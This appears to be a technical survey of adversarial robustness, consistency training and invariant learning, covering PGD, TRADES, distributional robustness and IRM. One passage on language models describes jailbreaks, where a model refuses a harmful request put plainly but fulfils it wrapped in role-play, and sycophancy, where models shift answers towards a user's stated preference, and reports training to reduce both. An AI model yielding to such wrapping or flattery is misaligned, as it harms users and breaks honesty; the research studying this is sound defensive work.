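# Adversarial robustness as context-invariant training, and whether it generalises to out-of-distribution inputs

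## Adversarial examples, distribution shift and invariance

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. The standard way to achieve it is adversarial training, in which the model learns from the most damaging alterations that a set of rules allows. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and since 2024 they have applied the idea to language models, which they train to answer a request the same way whatever text surrounds it. The term "context-invariant training" covers both, since it means any training that penalises a change of output when the context changes but the right answer does not. Such training is appealing for more than security, because a model that has learned to disregard what doesn't matter might also cope better with inputs unlike its training data,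 which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

### What ordinary training guarantees

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that maps an input $x$ to a label $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights. A loss function $\ell$ scores how bad the output is on one example. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the goal as the lowest expected loss over a whole data distribution. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimises the average over $N$ samples from it:

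$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If the samples are plentiful and the model has not merely memorised them, it should do about as well on fresh samples from the same distribution. The formula has no term for any other source of data. It also does not favour one way of reaching the right label over another that works equally well on the samples.

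*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

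Ordinary testing won't catch this, because people usually shuffle all their examples before splitting them into training and test sets, so the shortcut works equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the writers so that both sets contain a similar mix. Shuffling destroys the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next. The paper proposes keeping data from different sources apart, as separate environments with the same task under different conditions.

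### One altered photograph

A model can also fail on an image that looks exactly like one it gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, on a photograph of a panda and a slightly altered copy that people can't distinguish from the original. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3% (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

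To make the copy, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. They then moved every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

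Small perturbations can have large effects because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side contains about 150,000 numbers. With an average weight of 0.01, moving each number by only 0.007 shifts the total by more than 10. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. This fits the finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that most networks withstand a great deal of random noise, yet for almost any input a tiny step in some direction changes the label.

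The effect does not depend on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell 3s from 7s, then ran the same attack on it. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. This perturbation is much larger than the one used on the panda image, but people can still read the altered digits easily.

An adversarial example, then, is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The limits define the perturbation set, and "robust" means little until somebody has stated it. Two measures of the change $\delta$ dominate work on images:

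- $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, the largest change to any pixel value;
- $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the Euclidean length of the change as a whole.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, use separate limits of 8/255 on the largest change and 0.5 on the Euclidean length for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.7, more than three times the other limit. An attacker limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5 can change a single value by half the full brightness range, sixteen times what the 8/255 limit permits. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so resistance to one does not imply resistance to the other. Rotating a picture by a few degrees will usually break both limits without changing what the picture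 shows.

### Four tests under one name

Papers and press coverage use "robustness" for results from several different tests. The tests differ in whether the data come from the training distribution and whether an attacker can alter each input. The table gives results for all four combinations for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which ranked first under attack on the training distribution in Li and colleagues' published comparison.

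| | Training distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they come | 93.2% (clean accuracy) | 76.0% (OOD accuracy) |
| Attacker changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 70.7% (robust accuracy) | 44.4% (OOD robust accuracy) |

In the bottom row, an image counts as correct only if the attack fails to find a change that produces a wrong label. The attack may miss such a change, so these figures are upper bounds. Half the weight in the shifted data goes to four other image collections with the same classes, and half to CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage such as noise, blur or fog.

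The shift lowers this model's accuracy by 17 percentage points without an attacker and by 26 with one. Tests with and without an attacker can also rank models in opposite orders. Another model in the same comparison, trained with a method called DyART, scores 93.6% on clean data and 77.2% on shifted data, slightly better than the model in the table on both. Under attack it scores 64.7% and 39.6%, about five or six points worse on each. Which of the two is more robust depends on whether the concern is distribution shift alone or an attacker. A test can also keep the data and change the attack, for instance by allowing larger changes or shifts of colour. Li and colleagues count this separately, as a threat shift.

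### Two kinds of distribution shift

"Shifted data" is too coarse a category. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates the features of an input that determine its label from those that don't. An aeroplane, for example, has the same label whatever its colour, and whether it is parked or flying. The features that don't determine the label cause problems in two ways.

In a diversity shift, these features take values that never occurred in training, as when a model trained to recognise dogs and guitars in photographs has to recognise them in sketches. In a correlation shift, the values all occurred in training, but their relation to the label has changed. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST dataset with the digits coloured red or green. Colour correlates strongly with the label in the training environments, and the correlation is reversed in the test environment.

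Ye and colleagues turn this into two quantities between 0 and 1. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ range over the features that do not determine the label. Call $\mathcal{S}$ the set of values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

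$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. In the sketch example, if $z$ is the style of the picture, training and test share no values of $z$, so $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 1$ and $D_{\mathrm{cor}} = 0$. For the coloured digits, suppose there are two labels, half the digits are red in both distributions, and colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Each conditional probability then changes by 0.8, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}} = 0.8$ and $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 0$.

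Real datasets rarely come with a list of their spurious features, so Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to tell the two environments apart and applying the formulas to the features it learns. Most of the OOD benchmarks they measured were dominated by one kind of shift. Most of the training methods they compared beat plain ERM on at most one of the two kinds, so anyone claiming that a method "improves OOD generalisation" should specify the kind of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, an older term for cases where the inputs change but the distribution of labels given an input does not.

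Adversarial examples fit neither definition well, because an attacker tailors a separate change to each input and to the model under attack. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless attributes both adversarial and out-of-distribution failures to networks not learning the features that make an object what it is. This reasonable hypothesis would explain why a method that reduces one kind of failure might also reduce the other. But a change of 8/255 per pixel value cannot turn a photograph into a sketch or a red digit into a green one, so if training against such changes helps with either shift, it must do so indirectly.

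### Invariance and where to measure it

What all these cases share is a change to the input that should leave the answer alone. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the requirement as

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $g$ is the change. A model that satisfies this is invariant to $g$. Its neighbour is equivariance, $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where the output should change too, in a matching way.

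Sometimes $g$ can't be written as an operation on pixels or words. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) therefore defines invariance through a variable $Z$ that should not influence the prediction. If $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$ and all else stayed fixed, invariance requires $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$. For example, swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment. What belongs in $Z$ depends on the task. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should flip the predicted sentiment, but in the paper's example it should not change the prediction of how many readers will find the review helpful.

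Invariance alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly invariant. Training methods therefore combine a penalty for inconsistency with an ordinary loss or some other source of good answers.

A penalty can apply at three levels. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the changed input and $\tilde{y}$ for its correct label.

- *Output:* the model gives every possible label the same probability on $\tilde{x}$ as on $x$.
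- *Loss:* the model gives the correct label the same probability in both cases, so that $\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y}) \approx \ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.
- *Internal representation:* the numbers at some layer inside the network are the same for $\tilde{x}$ as for $x$.

If everything that the later layers receive is identical, the output is identical too. If the output is identical and the correct label has not changed, the loss is also identical. Neither converse holds in general. For example, a classifier might give "cat" 60% on two versions of a cat picture but put the remaining 40% on "dog" in one and on "fox" in the other, so that the outputs differ even though the loss is the same.

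Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, therefore call the loss-level penalty a weaker form of consistency, which they consider useful when altering an input changes the right answer. For example, if one zebra is removed from a picture of two, the correct answer to "How many zebras are there?" changes from 2 to 1. A penalty on the output or the representation would push the model to miss the difference, while a penalty on the loss only pushes it to do equally well on both questions. They also tested a toy problem with handwritten 6s and 9s, where they altered training images by turning them upside down and swapped the labels to match. On test digits turned by 45 degrees, output matching did worse as they increased its weight, and one version of the loss-level penalty was the only method that beat plain ERM.

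### The same question asked two ways

With language models, the altered part is usually text around a request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares a clean prompt with a wrapped prompt. The clean one asks what 2 + 2 is and offers (A) 5 and (B) 4. The wrapped one adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the same question. The model should give the same answer to both, because the sum is the same. A shift towards the user's apparent belief is called sycophancy, and it is common. When Irpan and colleagues attached wrong suggestions to multiple-choice exam questions, Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, avoided the suggested answer only 49% of the time. Jailbreaks have the same structure, in that the model refuses a harmful request put plainly but fulfils it when it is wrapped in role-play.

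The same levels of invariance apply here, and training for one again does not ensure the other. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B either to match its outputs across the two prompts or to match its internal activations. Both methods reduced sycophancy, but matching the outputs drove the activations further apart, and matching the activations hardly improved the match between outputs. Internal invariance can also be trained at different places in the model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties on the signal that runs from layer to layer, on the units within each layer, and on the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others.

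Two features of image robustness do not carry over so easily to text. Text has no agreed counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, so a person has to judge which additions to a prompt are irrelevant. A user who adds "write the sum in base 3" changes the right answer from 4 to 11, and a model that ignored the instruction would be wrong. The wrapped prompts in the sycophancy tests also come from templates, whereas an image attack searches for the change that does the most damage to a particular model. A good score on these tests is therefore closer to an average over likely wordings than to a guarantee against the worst one.

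Developers of both image and language models have to choose which changes to train on, and the models will face different ones in use. An image model trained to ignore small changes to pixels may later be given sketches, foggy scenes or a digit in the wrong colour. A language model trained to ignore "I like answer A" may later be given a flattering paragraph, an invented expert or a jailbreak written after its training ended. The question is whether training a model to ignore one set of changes also teaches it to ignore others.

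## How adversarial training penalises changes of output

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example as it comes. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each example that the perturbation set contains. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

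where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation set. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is training on the inputs that the attack produces. If the result is close to zero, hardly any input has a permitted change that fools the model, however an attacker might search for it.

An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the clean input and the loss after a single gradient-sign step, recomputing the step as the network's weights changed. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under the same single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But one step only roughly solves the inner maximisation. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way with large perturbations, the networks overfitted to the narrow family of examples that one step produces and had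 no resistance to a stronger attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step and keeps the result within the limits:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point in it. The procedure for each training image is as follows.

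1. Pick a random starting point inside the permitted set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value at the current point.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the model's weights on the final image, using the original label.

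For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. A pixel value of 100 can then end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Suppose the attack starts it at 103 and the gradient always points towards a higher value. The value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays. If changes to the other pixels reverse the gradient's sign along the way, the next step lowers the value, a correction that a single-step attack can't make.

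The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

PGD might also miss a worse change elsewhere in the set. To check, the same researchers restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The results are good evidence for this, but they don't rule out isolated worse points.

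Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up predicting the same class for every image.

### The right answer and the same answer

The min-max objective compares the output on the worst version of an input with the correct label, and never compares two outputs with each other. If the model does well on all versions, its outputs agree, but only because they all lie close to the label.

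Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES that compares the outputs directly. They split the robust error, the share of inputs for which some permitted version gets the wrong label, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ counts inputs that the model already gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ counts inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. TRADES has a term for each:

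$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in x+\mathcal{S}} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of this distance in the loss. The second term penalises any difference between the outputs on $x$ and $x'$, so it is the literal form of "same output in every context". Only the first term uses the correct label, so the second can also be computed on unlabelled data.

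Two hypothetical two-label classifiers show how the objectives differ. The first assigns the correct label a probability of 60% on the clean input and on every permitted version of it. The second assigns it 95% on the clean input but 60% on the worst permitted version. In the table, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same.

| | Min-max loss | TRADES, $1/\lambda = 1$ | TRADES, $1/\lambda = 6$ |
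|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all versions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 95% clean, 60% at worst | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.05 |

The min-max objective gives the two classifiers the same loss, because it depends only on the worst version of each input. TRADES gives a lower loss to the classifier that is more confident on clean inputs if the weight on consistency is low, and to the one that is equally unsure everywhere if the weight is high.

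The objectives also treat mistakes differently. If a model labels a clean photograph of a cat "dog", the min-max objective trains it to label the worst altered version "cat". The second term of TRADES trains it to give altered versions the same output as the clean photograph, here "dog", and only the first term pushes the clean output towards "cat". As $1/\lambda$ grows, TRADES tends towards a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line cut into short stretches whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly can be made wrong on all of them, because an attacker can move each point into a neighbouring stretch. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, with or without an attacker.

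TRADES starts the search for $x'$ at a tiny random offset from $x$. At $x' = x$ the two outputs are identical, so $D$ is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and PGD would never move. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES at $1/\lambda = 6$ reached 56.6% accuracy under a twenty-step attack, compared with 47.0% for the min-max network of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

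### A penalty on the input gradient

For small perturbations, a short calculation turns the min-max objective into ordinary training plus a penalty. Near $x$, the loss is approximately linear in the change:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$$

If each pixel value can move by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging $\delta$ is the gradient-sign step, in which each value adds $\epsilon$ times the size of its own gradient, so

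$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the worst $\delta$ points straight along the gradient and the penalty is $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$. In both cases the model pays for being sensitive to its input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that the Euclidean version matches "double backpropagation", a method from 1991 whose inventors wanted better accuracy on new data and had no attacker in mind. Xin and colleagues use the same approximation to compare adversarial training with penalties across environments.

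One can test the approximation by training on the penalty alone, with no attacked images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) does this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an attack limit of 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
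| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.2% | 56.1% |

The penalty thus achieved over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with about 63% of the computation per batch. This seems to support the approximation strongly, but the result depended on the network's activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. The penalty worked with smooth activation functions, but with ReLU, which has a kink at zero, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy hardly rose.

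*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides direct evidence that the loss isn't always close to linear. It traced the exact behaviour of networks along straight lines through the input space and found more bends in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. The gradient penalty is therefore a good guide to the effect of adversarial training when the changes are small and the network is smooth. For larger changes, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the worst point in the set.

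### The worst nearby distribution

Adversarial training also has an interpretation in terms of whole distributions, which brings it closer to the question of distribution shift. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) minimises the expected loss on the worst distribution within some distance of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

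*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) defines $W$ as the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average transport cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving examples. Label changes have infinite cost, so only the inputs move. Some other distances only allow existing inputs to become more or less frequent, but a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with inputs that $P_0$ never produces, which are the inputs that make up a diversity shift.

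The link to the min-max objective is exact if the limit applies to the largest distance that any example moves instead of the average distance. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the worst expected loss over all distributions within this limit equals the adversarial loss, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states the same result. The two are equal because an opponent who may move every example by up to $\epsilon$ maximises the expected loss by moving each one to the point in its range where the loss is highest, and the moved examples together form one of the permitted distributions.

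A limit on the average gives the opponent more freedom. With an average budget of 8/255, they could leave nine images in ten alone and move the tenth by 80/255. Sinha and colleagues make this problem manageable by replacing the limit with a price $\gamma$ on movement, so that each training example $x_0$ contributes

$$\sup_{x}\,\big\{\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}$$

where $c$ is the cost of moving $x_0$ to $x$. If the loss is smooth and the price high enough, this expression has a single peak, which gradient steps find reliably. The method then comes with a certificate, an upper limit on the loss under any distribution within a given distance. A high price means a small distance, however, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate shifts.

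*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a bound that makes the role of distance explicit:

$$\mathrm{Risk}'(\theta)\;\le\;\mathrm{Risk}_A(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{R}$$

$\mathrm{Risk}'$ is the error rate on the new distribution, $\mathrm{Risk}_A$ is the error rate on the old one when an attacker can move each example by up to $R$, and $\mu$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. At most a fraction $\mu/R$ of the new examples can lie further than $R$ from their counterparts in the old distribution, and $\mathrm{Risk}_A$ bounds the errors on the rest. If a model's error under attack is 30% and the new inputs lie an average of $R/10$ from their counterparts, its error on them is at most 40%. Once the average distance reaches $R$, the bound allows any error rate, so the distributional interpretation gives no guarantee for a shift as large as the one from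 photographs to sketches.

### Worst-case and random changes

Altering the training inputs at random can also teach invariance, and it takes less compute than adversarial training. The penalty is then an average over random changes instead of the maximum that adversarial training uses. Training on small random noise gives almost no protection against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on inputs with random noise of the same size as their attack, and the attack still produced error rates of 86% and 90%, about the same as with no defence.

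*Virtual adversarial training* shows why the choice of direction matters so much. In this method, by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, the penalty is the difference between the model's output on $x$ and its output on the worst nearby input, much like the second term of TRADES. Since this difference is zero and at its minimum when the inputs are equal, its first-order term vanishes, and for a small change $\delta$

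$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The matrix $H$ describes how fast the output changes as the input moves in each direction. The worst input change of length $\epsilon$ gives a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. The average penalty for a random change of the same length is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the mean of all the eigenvalues. If a model of CIFAR-10 images were sensitive in only one of the 3,072 input dimensions, the average penalty for a random change would be 3,072 times smaller than the penalty for the worst change.

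Penalising changes of output under worst-case changes to the input can also reduce error on ordinary images. Miyato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, and measured a test error of 18.6% when the penalty used random changes to the input and 14.9% when it used worst-case ones. With all 50,000 labels, the error was 6.7% with no penalty, 6.3% with random changes and 5.8% with worst-case ones.

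Random changes do better when they are large and realistic. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) altered images with randomly chosen image-processing operations and paraphrased text by translating it from English to French and back. They trained the model to give the same output on the original and the altered version. On ImageNet, with labels for a tenth of the images, this raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8%. On film reviews, with 20 labelled examples, the error rate was 4.2%.

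Xie and colleagues treat inputs as points in a network, with two inputs linked if an alteration can turn one into the other. If the model gives linked inputs the same label, one labelled example determines the label of every input connected to it. Larger and more varied alterations create more links. They assume that no alteration changes the right answer, since one bad link would spread a wrong label to a whole group of inputs. As a precaution, they left out examples on which the model was not confident.

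So a worst-case search covers a small set of changes thoroughly, while random augmentation samples sparsely from a larger set. Training a language model on prompts wrapped in templates is closer to random augmentation in this respect.

The methods also differ in which outputs they adjust. Virtual adversarial training and the augmentation method use a frozen copy of the current model to hold the output on the original input fixed, and adjust only the output on the altered input. TRADES lets both change, so the output on the original input can also move towards the output on the altered input.

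### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

A linear classifier shows what a model gives up under this kind of training. Suppose it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. On a typical positive example, one strong feature has value 1 and weight 1, and a hundred weak features each have value 0.1 and weight 0.1. The total, or margin, is

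$$1\times 1 + 100\times(0.1\times 0.1) = 2$$

Half of the margin comes from the weak features. If an attacker lowers every feature by 0.1, the strong feature still contributes 0.9 but the weak ones contribute nothing, so the margin falls from 2 to 0.9. For a linear classifier, this loss of 1.1 is exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Random changes of plus or minus 0.1 per feature would typically shift the margin by only about 0.14.

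Suppose training can redistribute the weights but must keep their current Euclidean length of $\sqrt{2}$. The original weights give the largest possible margin when there is no attacker. Under attack, weight on a weak feature adds nothing to the margin, so the best choice is to use only the strong feature, with a weight of $\sqrt{2}$. This raises the margin under attack from 0.9 to 1.27 but lowers the clean margin from 2 to 1.41. The model no longer uses the weak features, even though they all pointed to the right answer.

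In adversarial logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the same quantity appears inside the loss:

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $b$ is a constant. The penalty on $\|w\|_1$ that is commonly added to the loss pushes the weights towards zero however well the model does. In adversarial training, this effect fades once the margin comfortably exceeds the amount by which an attacker can reduce it.

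Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a version of this result with noisy data. In their setting, the strong feature matches the label with some probability, say 95%, and many weak features each correlate slightly with the label. An ordinary linear classifier combines the weak features and gets more than 99% of clean examples right, but less than 1% under an attack that can reverse their correlation with the label. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature alone, so its accuracy is 95% with or without the attack. On handwritten digits, they found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them.

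Adversarial training keeps or removes a feature according to its size relative to $\epsilon$, regardless of whether the feature is spurious. It can remove a faint texture that happens to go with one class in the training photographs, which would help on photographs without the texture. But an attack of size 0.1 leaves the colour of a red or green digit easy to read. In the example, the weight on the strong feature rises from 1 to 1.41 whether that feature is the digit's colour or its shape.

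## Invariance across environments and its formal link to adversarial training

Adversarial training alone can't distinguish spurious features from genuine ones, but data from several sources can help. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between grass and cows varies, while a cow's shape is associated with the label in both. Arjovsky and colleagues based a training method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on this idea.

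### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires $w$ to be the best classifier on these features in each environment. With the usual losses, inputs with the same features must then have the same average label across environments. IRM therefore holds the relation between features and label constant, whereas adversarial training holds the output constant when the input changes.

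Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. If the noise in $Y$ has variance 10, the best linear prediction puts a weight of 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$. If it has variance 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. A prediction from $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in both cases, so it satisfies the invariance constraint. It is less accurate in training, but it still works in a new environment where something else determines $X_2$.

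Minimising the loss in the worst training environment would not find this solution. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this approach amounts to ordinary training on some weighted mixture of the environments, and a model trained on any such mixture relies on $X_2$.

### Two penalties that approximate the constraint

The IRM constraint puts one optimisation problem inside another, which is impractical for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a simpler test. Multiply the model's whole output $f$ by a number $w$ that equals 1. If the output is already as good as it can be in an environment, a slightly larger or smaller $w$ won't lower the loss there, so the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. IRMv1 penalises any other value:

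$$\min_f\;\sum_e\Big[R^e(f)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot f)\big|^2\Big]$$

In a test case with coloured digits, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Suppose a model uses only colour and is always 85% confident. Its confidence is correct on average across the two training environments, but too low in the first and too high in the second. The derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087, and the penalty is 0.0075 in each environment. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has no penalty in either. However, its total loss over both environments before the penalty is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour model, so its IRMv1 objective is lower only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

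*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) penalises differences in loss between environments instead. Its practical version, V-REx, which researchers have since applied to language models too, minimises

$$\sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

The colour model has losses of 0.34 and 0.51 in the two environments, and the shape model has 0.56 in both, so the shape model has the lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds about 37. As $\beta$ grows without limit, only models with equal losses in all training environments remain acceptable.

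*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains that risk extrapolation comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst mixture of the training environments. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights in the mixture, so it covers environments more extreme than any in the training data. The variance penalty is a smoother way to do this.

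But equal losses are not always desirable. In the example with the cause and the effect, the correct prediction from $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because $Y$ is noisier there, and V-REx would penalise it. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, also objected that V-REx lacked theoretical support, and proposed a slightly different penalty that had it.

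### When the penalties fail

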